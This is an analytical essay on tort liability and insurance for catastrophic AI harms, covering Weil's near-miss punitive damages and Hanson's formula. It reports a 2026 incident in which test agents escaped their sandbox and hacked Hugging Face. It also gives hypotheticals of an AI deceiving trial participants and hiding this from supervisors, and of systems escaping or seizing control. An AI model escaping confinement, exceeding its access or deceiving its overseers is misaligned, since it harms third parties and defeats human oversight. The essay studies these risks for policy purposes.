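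The last argument for strict liability is that the developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. It chooses the training data, tests the model and decides when to release it, while most customers cannot see how the model works. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites economic studies that support this view and find that the user's share of control shrinks as models become more autonomous. Ramakrishnan gives a hypothetical exception, in which a university obtains a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. The university could have prevented the resulting misdiagnosis much more easily than the developer could.

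### What developers do not earn

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, while they earn only part of the benefit they create. For example, a chatbot's answers about safe doses of medicine might be worth $10 million a year to users and earn the developer $2 million, while a few users misuse the information and do $4 million of harm. The answers leave society $6 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million on them, so it would make the chatbot refuse. Under negligence, the developer would let the chatbot answer if it took reasonable care and trusted the courts to recognise that.

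Weil responds, as Shavell does, that developers should pay for the harm and the benefits should be subsidised separately. In this example, the government could pay the developer for the $8 million of benefit it doesn't capture. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could do this precisely enough. A general grant for AI research would not change the chatbot's answers, because the developer would still lose $2 million by answering. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular users. He also doubts that the market would keep useful products available under heavy liability, and gives vaccines as a case where it probably failed to.

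This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does, but a much weaker one against strict liability for a narrow set of disasters. Few people would lose much if a chatbot refused to help design a new pathogen, and the refusal could prevent enormous harm. The difficulty is writing a rule that covers those cases without covering the medicine questions.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

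American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that they could add the training and deployment of advanced AI to the list. He also wants courts to interpret foreseeable AI harms broadly, so that a developer could not escape liability merely because nobody had predicted exactly how an accident would happen. State judges could make both changes without legislation, but Weil would prefer a statute because developers would then know the rule before the first accident.

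Ramakrishnan thinks that courts would resist. They have generally applied this doctrine to people who use dangerous things and not to people who sell them, so a gun shop is not strictly liable for a shooting. The current *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, also excludes any activity in common use. As more companies train models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to call the activity uncommon. (Shavell would drop the requirement altogether.)

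A legislature could ignore these precedents, but it would still have to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can carry out a whole cyberattack on a power company by itself, one that can find flaws in complicated software, and one that can find flaws in simple software. The first is the most dangerous, but there is no natural cutoff for abnormal danger, and defenders need the same skills to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. In his view, anyone choosing a cutoff would have to weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases.

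He is right that the line would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many useful legal lines, including speed limits. A developer might prefer a clear threshold to a jury's opinion of its conduct. Legislators could also base the rule on what happened, which would avoid the need to classify abilities.

### Critical AI Occurrences

Trout's proposal takes this approach for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved, such as a biological or nuclear weapon, or what was hit, such as critical infrastructure. For these events, the developer's liability to outsiders would be strict, exclusive and limited, a combination Trout took from the law on nuclear power. He would also require developers to insure against this liability. Trout wrote the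 proposal as an independent researcher, before he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

Strict liability here means that a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful or, in most cases, by blaming the victim. It could still refuse to pay for losses that the claimant wrongfully caused or failed to limit, such as those a hospital suffered because it left its backup systems switched off for a week after the attack.

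Under exclusive liability, which lawyers call channelling, victims could claim only from the developer. In the hospital case, they could not sue the cloud company that hosted the model or the software firm that built an application on it. Victims would know whom to sue, and there would be less litigation over how to divide the blame. Channelling would also help insurers. If a single attack could lead to claims against ten companies, an insurer that covers all ten has to hold capital against ten policies. With channelling, only the developer's policy is exposed, so the same capital can support a higher coverage limit.

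Channelling also removes liability as a reason for everyone else to be careful. If Ramakrishnan's university retrained a model so badly that it caused a catastrophe, the developer would owe all the damages and the university none. A developer could address this by contract, for example by charging careless customers more or requiring them to reimburse it. That might work for a university that has signed an agreement, but not for thieves or for someone who downloads an openly released model and never deals with the developer. Trout's view that developers have most of the control seems reasonable for models they run on their own servers, but much less so for models they have released.

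Developers and victims would also dispute which events qualify as critical. With a threshold of $10 billion, victims would have to prove negligence after a $9 billion accident but not after an $11 billion one. A developer facing $300 billion of claims would want the event classified as critical so that the cap applied, while one facing $9 billion would insist that nothing worse could have happened. Expert witnesses would argue at length over whether something worse "easily could have" happened. Trout leaves the criteria open, so his scheme would need an official body to decide quickly.

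### What a cap costs

Limited liability is the most disputed part of the design. Trout expects that without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive and discourage useful AI development. He also observes that liability is already limited in practice, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay more than it owns. If the law set the cap well above a developer's assets and required insurance up to the cap, developers would cover more harm than they do now.

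Whether he is right depends on the developer's wealth. Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and that a disaster has a 90% chance of doing $100 billion of harm and a 10% chance of doing $2 trillion. The expected harm is then $2.9 billion a year. The table compares what two developers could expect to pay, assuming that each would pay up to its entire worth.

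| Billions of dollars a year | Developer worth $50 billion | Developer worth $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cap of $200 billion, fully insured | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Trout's scheme more than doubles the price of risk for the smaller developer and cuts it almost in half for the larger one. He made the argument in 2024, before Anthropic went public at about $1.1 trillion. A cap of $200 billion is no longer well above what the owners of the richest developers could lose.

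A liability cap most weakens the incentive to take precautions against the worst outcomes. Suppose the larger developer could spend $0.5 billion a year on a containment system that would reduce every $2 trillion disaster to a $100 billion one. The system would be worth $1.9 billion a year to society. It would save the developer $1 billion a year without a cap, but only $0.1 billion with the cap. The developer would therefore buy it only if there were no cap.

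Trout answers that the size of the penalty hardly affects safety spending on such rare events. He thinks raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. He gives no data for this, and there may be none. Even if he is right, reducing activity could be the correct response when it imposes trillions of dollars of uncompensated risk on other people.

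Weil objects that nuclear power is the wrong precedent. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it matters less that the operator does not pay the full cost of an accident. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe because they might work out how to do it. He thinks capped liability makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims.

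Even compensation would be hard to guarantee at this level. Trout later estimated that a single company could buy at most $20 billion of insurance, a tenth of a $200 billion policy. Unless developers pooled their money or the state backed them, the cap would have to be much lower, which would weaken deterrence further.

### Two doubts about relying on tort law

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks strict liability might hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In an abstract posted by Robinette, another torts scholar, he points out that many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. When a company's liability insurer pays them as well, the public buys two policies for the same injury, one through its own premiums and the other through higher prices.

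Suppose strict liability made AI companies pay an extra $1 billion a year to injured people, whose own insurers would have covered $800 million of it. If delivering each dollar of damages costs another dollar, roughly as Shavell estimates, consumers would pay $2 billion in higher prices. Even if their insurers reclaimed the $800 million and cut premiums to match, the public would pay a net $1.2 billion for $200 million of new cover. The change would be worthwhile only if it also prevented at least $1 billion of harm a year.

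That objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, where preventing the harm matters more and the victims' own insurers might refuse to pay or go bankrupt. Geistfeld also accepts that a large enough gain in safety would justify the cost. Imposing strict liability only for Critical AI Occurrences would avoid most of the duplication he worries about.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, doubts that tort law is a good way to govern AI. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warns that American judges and juries have steadily stretched the definitions meant to limit liability, and he compares the results to a casino. He wants AI companies and their business customers to settle most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. For example, a developer might offer a florist generous protection and a hospital much less. In return for taking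 part, developers would be immune from tort claims.

A reader of the essay objected that this misses the main question of what a careless developer owes to a stranger who never signed a contract. Ball says the contracts could include payments to third parties. But the two companies writing the contract would have little reason to be generous to a bystander who takes no part in the negotiation, so the state would have to set a minimum payment. Ball concedes that contracts are not suited to catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic.

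Weil argues more persuasively that managers tend to put extreme risks out of their minds because the costs are too large to think about, so the threat of liability does little to change what they do. The RAND primer similarly warns that some developers may dismiss serious risks because of their own unusual opinions. If so, they might never consider the precaution that looked profitable in the examples above. Weil would therefore require insurance, so that a company has to pay for the risk now even if its managers do not believe in it.

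Ramakrishnan defends negligence but worries that liability can discourage developers from studying and disclosing the dangers of their own models. A safety researcher's memo warning of a risk could save lives, but after an accident it could also show a jury that the company knew. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Such evidence helps claimants, so a cynical company might decide to study its models' dangers less. Ramakrishnan therefore says that society urgently needs regulators or independent experts who can check whether developers are investigating the risks.

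American experts seem to share the concern. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 of them to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts were not very hopeful about most of the measures, but thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They answered in early 2025, when the technology was less advanced and the political situation was different.

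### The law in force

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against disasters such as mass deaths or cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage, and the state attorney general could have sued those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, which became law a year later, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not make them pay victims. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

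These disclosure laws could still help someone who sues for negligence. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, the claimant can cite the precautions it failed to take. Another California law, AB 316, prevents companies from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to adopt it. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded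 Harms, Bounded Law*, interprets both directives as a response to the disadvantages that victims of AI face in court.

The Product Liability Directive will be more useful for ordinary consumer injuries than for catastrophes. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital could not recover the cost of its ruined equipment. It also applies only to products that have reached the market. Ramakrishnan raises the same problem with American product liability, which would not cover a model that escaped while the developer was using it internally. He reports that the first known escape of this kind has already happened.

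### Bills to impose, limit or block liability

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules similar to product liability. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee also covers businesses that deploy AI and contract terms that limit liability unfairly. A separate draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would let state and federal attorneys general and private claimants sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn, according to National Law Review. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it when the law firm Manatt reviewed it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, and Manatt considered it unlikely to advance as written.

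The White House wants to reduce AI developers' liability, and its framework of 20 March 2026 asks Congress to pre-empt state laws on the subject, overriding them with federal law (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* describes one part as something like a shield for developers against penalties when other people use their models unlawfully. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is among the main catastrophic risks, so a broad shield would remove liability where the case for it is strongest.

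In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists audits and pre-emption among its main provisions. The draft would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argues that no such law can pass without support from both parties.

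Other proposals would offer immunity in exchange for safety measures. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury suits if a state-approved private body had certified them. Ball suggests that developers could either accept a central regulator in return for limits on their liability or earn protection by following industry standards. Either would make it clearer to developers what the law requires. But a certified developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and if the standard proved too weak, the victims would bear the loss. Private certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient.

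Judges may change liability rules before Congress does. The American Law Institute, which writes the *Restatements*, has a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, whose drafters include Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. Both have criticised broad strict liability, so the project seems more likely to refine negligence than to replace it.

Its influence will depend on what Congress pre-empts. A freeze on state AI statutes could still allow ordinary negligence suits, since courts developed negligence law long before AI and it applies to everyone. A federal shield against liability for misuse could block those suits. If Congress passed such a shield without a substitute for the liability it removed, the families of the hospital patients could sue the gang, if it were found, but not the developer.

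## Making developers pay for near misses

However strict the liability rule, no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, destroys the legal system or kills everyone. Weil and the economist Robin Hanson have each proposed charging the developer earlier, when its AI system causes a smaller, related harm. A developer that expects to pay heavily for a near miss has a reason to remove the danger behind it, which may also prevent the catastrophe.

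In *Foom Liability*, Hanson (2023) would set the charge with a fixed formula. Weil (2024) would ask juries to estimate how much catastrophic risk the developer took and award that amount as punitive damages. Both would make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. But both schemes depend on somebody being hurt, so nobody has a claim if engineers shut down an escaped AI agent before it does any damage.

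### Weil's punitive damages

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer ignores most of it because it could never pay $10 trillion. Suppose also that the same weaknesses cause a small accident about once a century. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, the developer would pay an average of $100 million a year in punitive damages, equal to the expected harm.

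This example has 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, so each near miss carries a thousandth of the $10 trillion. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this ratio limits what his rule can do. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a harm 1,000 times as large as the most an insurer could pay, but with ten near misses, the harm can be only ten times as large. The table sets the most an insurer could pay at $20 billion, which is Trout's estimate of what a single company could insure.

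| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages per near miss, for a $10 trillion catastrophe | Largest catastrophe the rule can fully charge for, if the developer can pay $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $20 trillion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $200 billion |

Ordinary damages can deal with larger harms when a developer can pay more. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil estimated that the insurance market tops out at about $10 billion, although his paper had assumed that $1 trillion might be insurable. He would have courts start with a low figure and let developers prove that it is too low. If a developer showed that it had a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would deal with harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would cover only the risk of something worse.

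Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Weil supposes the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. On this view, the developer was lucky that the system revealed its willingness to deceive people while pursuing such a modest goal.

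A developer's systems may do many kinds of harm, and some say much more about catastrophic risk than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for dividing the total among plaintiffs. With the symbols slightly changed, a plaintiff's punitive damages are:

*S = U × (c/C) × (e/E)*

*U* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, *c* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C* is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of that accident also halve the catastrophic risk, *e* is 1, but if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average of *e* across all the payable harms.

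Suppose *U* is $100 million, and the developer should expect its agents to cause $10 million of losses by deceiving people and another $10 million through honest mistakes. If *e* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for mistakes, the average *e* is 0.6. If each group of victims lost $10 million, the victims of deception would share about $83 million in punitive damages and the victims of mistakes would share about $17 million.

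The formula gives the right total only if *C* accounts for the chance that no accident would happen. Suppose that each small accident in the once-a-century example does $10 million of harm. The expected harm is then $100,000 a year, so *C* is $100,000 and the formula gives $10 billion. But Weil suggests that juries could estimate *C* from the harm the system has actually done. *C* would then be $10 million and the award only $100 million, so the developer would expect to pay $1 million a year for a $100 million risk.

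The clinical trial has the same problem. A $2 billion award is correct only if the developer could be certain of facing a lawsuit like this. If it should have expected a 10% chance of one, the award should be $20 billion.

Weil would apply the same method to human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to AXRP, which comes to $80 quadrillion for eight billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be an expected loss of $80 billion. But Weil points out that in almost every state nobody can sue for what the dead person lost by dying, only for suffering before death and for what the survivors lost. Taken literally, the law would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts that any court would read the law that literally, but he would like states to change their wrongful-death statutes.

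### Hanson's formula

"Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it. In the scenario that worries Hanson's opponents, a system working to improve itself makes a huge, secret advance. It becomes an agent with wide-ranging goals, those goals change, its owners fail to notice in time, and it kills everyone. Hanson argues that because this scenario requires so many separate events, there should be many failures in which only some of them happen. For example, a system might be caught trying to hide its plans, or it might escape but be unable to do much damage.

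His formula for the damages a developer would owe is:

*D = (M + H) × Fᴺ*

*H* is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose *M*, a fixed sum, and *F*, a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that helped cause the harm: the AI was self-improving, was agentic, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who negligently failed to monitor it, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property.

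Suppose *M* and *H* are both $10 million and *F* is 3. If five conditions contributed, *D* is $20 million × 243, or $4.86 billion.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million |
| 1 | $60 million |
| 3 | $540 million |
| 5 | $4.86 billion |
| 8 | $131 billion |

The fixed sum *M* matters when an alarming failure does little damage. If five conditions contributed to a $10,000 harm, the developer would owe about $2.4 billion with *M*, but $2.4 million without it.

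According to Weil, Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil thinks it would not limit their discretion much. A court would still have to decide whether a system counts as "self-improving" if its engineers used it to write some of its successor's code. Weil also finds the formula fairly arbitrary and sees no good reason to give every condition the same weight.

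Under Weil's method, punitive damages of about $4.86 billion would be right if roughly one near miss in 2,000 turned into a $10 trillion catastrophe. With *F* at 3, Hanson's formula in effect assumes that each further condition makes a near miss three times as likely to turn into a catastrophe, which is arbitrary because nobody has evidence for that number or any other. The formula's advantage is that developers could estimate what they might owe before a trial. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested designing a simple formula that approximates Weil's. Weil agreed that it would be valuable, but he does not think anyone knows how to do it yet.

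### Is the rule cheap if the danger is small?

Hanson is less worried about an imminent AI catastrophe than many of the people he is addressing, and he offers his rule as one both sides could accept. The rule gives developers a strong reason to reduce the danger if it is large, and will cost almost nothing if it is small, because near misses will be rare and courts will award little.

This argument works only if the eight conditions are rare in harmless systems. They are much more common than in 2023, because an ordinary commercial product can now be agentic and do a wide range of tasks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. If a court decided that the agent had stolen the place, three conditions would apply,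 and the developer would owe $270 million under the numbers above.

Legislators could best avoid this by dropping the two conditions that most agents now meet. They could instead set *M* at $1,000, which would reduce the bill to less than $30,000 but remove most of the penalty for alarming failures that happen to do little damage. That penalty is the reason for having *M*.

The insurance requirement could also be expensive even if the danger is small, because insurers cannot know that it is and have to hold capital in case it is not. If they held $10 billion against a $10 billion policy, and their investors wanted a 10% return, the policy would cost $1 billion a year before anyone made a claim. It would cost less if the same capital could also back unrelated risks, but the price would still reflect the insurers' uncertainty as well as the true danger.

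Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave Hanson's idea qualified approval: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition. Developers could move to a country without the rule, and Weil notes that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with few assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

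Peter McCluskey, a blogger who supports Hanson's proposal, would require the most ambitious AI companies worldwide to carry insurance for somewhere between $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. He worries less about companies that know they might kill everyone than about overconfident ones that would still respond to the threat of paying for a medium-sized accident. He guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive and that the requirement has only a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, but he considers it worthwhile given the stakes. He expects companies would probably find ways around the rule, since it is hard to define which research is dangerous enough to need insurance.

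### Will there be enough near misses?

The most dangerous AI system might give no warning. Weil accepts that a system that understands its situation well could behave until it had a chance to escape human control for good. Filan suggested that systems might be either harmless or so capable that they get away with whatever they do, leaving hardly any cases in between. Weil replied that some systems will have short-sighted goals and not mind being caught, and that others will try to take control before they are able to. He also thinks a system that gives no warning may resemble others that do, but he admits he does not know how common near misses will be.

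Weil adds that his rule can work even if few near misses happen, as long as developers expect to pay for them. In the best case, fear of a $10 billion award would make developers so careful that no court has to impose one. But courts would still need some cases to make that threat believable, unless a statute already states the rule clearly.

Events in 2026 suggest that AI systems sometimes fail in alarming ways without causing a catastrophe. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, and that Anthropic found three similar cases when it investigated its own models. These incidents are some evidence against the view that there will be no warnings. They are weaker evidence about the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, because no one knows how many of them came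 from a weakness that could cause a catastrophe.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. It could train its agents to stop doing things that lead to lawsuits without changing what they would do if they had a chance to seize control. This is why Weil wants to weight punitive damages by how closely the two risks move together. His formula also partly guards against the problem by raising the damages per accident as accidents become rarer. If the developer in the first example made its small accidents ten times rarer without making a catastrophe any less likely, the damages for each remaining accident would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, and its expected bill would still be $100 million a year.

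That defence fails if the award exceeds what the developer can pay or if the small accidents disappear. A developer worth $20 billion would cut its expected punitive damages by four-fifths if it made small accidents ten times rarer than at the start of the example, because it would go from owing $10 billion once a century to losing $20 billion once in a thousand years. Hanson's formula has no such adjustment, so a developer under it would save money by preventing small accidents, whatever happened to the larger risk.

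Developers could also hide near misses instead of preventing them, and Weil's rule would strengthen the incentive Ramakrishnan worries about, which is to avoid studying dangers. A jury could award ten times as much if a developer's safety team had internally estimated a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Courts could respond by assuming the worst about developers that had not investigated the dangers, and rewards for whistleblowers would make hiding an incident riskier.

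### What juries would have to estimate

Under Weil's proposal, juries would decide how risky a reasonable person in the developer's position would have thought a particular system was when the developer trained or released it. They would not have to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, experts could test whether it was capable of doing so and then estimate how likely it was to try. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum for *U*, since the experts would not have thought of every danger.

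The jury should not revise those odds in light of the accident, because the developer did not know it would happen. The accident may still show what the developer should have known. For example, if an agent deceived its supervisors in a clinical trial, the jury can fairly ask whether earlier tests had shown signs of the same behaviour.

These estimates would be extremely uncertain. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, which would change the award in the first example from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil argues that this matters less than it seems, because juries already set dollar amounts for pain and suffering, and because developers will take the right amount of care if awards are correct on average, even if individual juries make large mistakes. He adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks when they decide how strict to be,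 and have to do it before they have seen the system fail.

His point about averages holds only for developers that can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries award $2 billion and half award $18 billion. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion would pay an average of $6 billion, so it would take too little care. Judges would make this worse if they reduced excessive awards more often than they raised inadequate ones.

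### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness. Weil would drop this requirement for catastrophic risks, because the economic argument for punitive damages does not depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky made that argument decades ago. Weil admits that courts did not adopt it, and he does not expect them to accept his proposal either.

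The size of the awards is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The clinical-trial award is 200 times the participants' losses. If a court limited it to nine times their losses, they would receive $90 million instead of $2 billion.

*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is a more favourable precedent. The Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But most of that potential harm was to the company that sued. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the case. Weil thinks a statute might address some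 of the constitutional concerns by giving developers fair warning of what they could owe.

Many states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because insurance would soften the punishment. These bans would undermine both proposals, which depend on insurance to make sure that developers can pay. The bans make little sense for damages meant to put a price on risk, so any statute that adopted either proposal should exempt those damages.

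Weil says that legislators almost always limit liability when they change tort law, and that many of the state legislators he has spoken to are afraid of opposing the technology industry. He hopes to have the idea ready for a time when politicians feel they must do something about AI and liability looks moderate compared with a ban. If the politics never change, a government could still charge developers for the risk in advance, without a near miss or a lawsuit.

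### An illustration: the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case so far for testing the two rules. The calculations here are only illustrative, because neither rule is law and the amounts are assumptions.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from attempting dangerous attacks, and had confined them to an isolated environment with limited network access (Zick, 2026, *When AI Becomes The Hacker*). The models found an unknown flaw in the software around them, broke out, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. Early accounts said they were looking for the test answers.

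*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. They reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had reached its users. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Porcaro describes the data known to have been compromised by late July as fairly benign.

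How much OpenAI would owe under Hanson's formula depends on how a court applied his conditions.

| Hanson's condition | What happened | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | The agents carried out the attack without human direction | Yes |
| Wide scope of tasks | The models were general-purpose, though the test was narrow | Probably |
| Stealing non-owner property | The agents used stolen credentials and reached private data | Probably |
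| Intentional deception | Using stolen credentials meant posing as an authorised user | Disputed |
| Negligent owner monitoring | OpenAI took nearly a week to realise what had happened | Disputed |
| Fighting owners for self-control | The agents broke out of their confinement, perhaps only to do better on the test | Disputed |
| Self-improving | The published accounts describe hacking, not self-modification | Probably not |
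| Values changing greatly | The agents seem to have been pursuing the test they were given | Probably not |

Suppose again that *M* and *H* are each $10 million and *F* is 3. OpenAI would owe $540 million if the court accepted only the first three conditions, and $14.58 billion if it also accepted the three disputed ones. The true size of *H* is unclear too. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but that was a bargaining demand and may have little to do with the company's losses.

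Weil's rule would produce an even wider range. Suppose the catastrophe is a $1 trillion cyberattack, and OpenAI should have expected about one test in 20 to end in a $10 million breach. Punitive damages would be $2 billion if the jury accepted a claimant's expert's estimate that each test carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of the catastrophe, but $2 million if it accepted an OpenAI expert's estimate of 1 in 10 million. Hanson's formula narrows the range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 27, as he intended, though the true risk could lie outside the narrower range.

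The two sides would also argue about how closely the breach was related to a catastrophe. OpenAI could say that better isolation of its test environment would have stopped the agents without making its released models any safer. The claimant could answer that a developer's ability to confine a model would matter most if a more dangerous one tried to escape. The claimant has the better argument, because developers have to test their most dangerous models before they know how to make them safe.

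Under current law, punitive damages would be unlikely. Fortune reports that OpenAI staff have repeatedly said the AI acted in a way the company "did not intend", and Delangue told reporters he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A claimant would therefore have to prove recklessness. Zick thinks running hacking models without safeguards in a weak enclosure begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care, but that would establish only negligence. *We should push for no fault liability* proposes that courts treat the incident as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face, and look at the AI's intent wherever the law requires intent. If courts accepted that, a claimant might qualify for punitive damages without any change to the malice requirement.

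Someone would still have to sue. Delangue asked for computing power and records of what the agents had done, but did not file a lawsuit. A company that depends on the AI industry may prefer a private deal with a developer to years in court, and the public would then get no benefit from the near miss. The prospect of a multibillion-dollar award might persuade such a company to sue. But Hanson wants most of the money to go to a much wider group than the victims, and Weil has also suggested that victims should not keep all of it. Keeping less of the award would give victims less reason to refuse a settlement.

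A public official could sue instead. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, possibly so they can use consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws against the company. A state could bring such a case even if Hugging Face had settled, but legislators did not write those laws to make companies pay for catastrophes that never happened.

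## Compulsory insurance and insurers as private regulators

Weil and Hanson would both require developers to carry insurance, mainly so that somebody could pay the damages. Compulsory insurance might also make developers safer, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance, and they disagree about how often it works.

### When insurance reduces harm

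Both sides accept that insurers sometimes prevent accidents. They disagree about whether insurance reduces the harm companies do overall. Let *M* be the extra harm that policyholders do because someone else will pay (moral hazard), and *R* the harm that the insurer's loss prevention avoids. Insurance reduces harm only if *R* is greater than *M*, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". Strictly, he asks whether insurance brings care closer to the best level for society, so an insurer that scared developers into withdrawing useful, fairly safe products would not count as a success.

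Suppose a wealthy developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and a precaution costing $8 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer takes the precaution because it saves $20 million a year in expected damages. If the developer then buys full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on the precaution, the precaution no longer saves it any money. The developer drops it, and the expected harm rises by $20 million a year.

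The insurer can restore the developer's incentive to take the precaution by offering a discount on the premium. With a $500 million deductible, the precaution would save the developer $5 million a year on its own share of the loss and save the insurer $15 million. If the insurer passed on a third of its saving as a discount, the developer would save $10 million in total and take the precaution again. But this only returns the expected harm to its level before anyone bought insurance.

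To do better, the insurer has to prevent accidents that an uninsured developer would have caused. Suppose five such developers have all taken the precaution, and $30 million a year of research could halve each one's remaining risk. No developer would fund the research on its own, because it would reduce that developer's damages by only $10 million. An insurer that covered all five would fund it, because it would save $37.5 million in claims.

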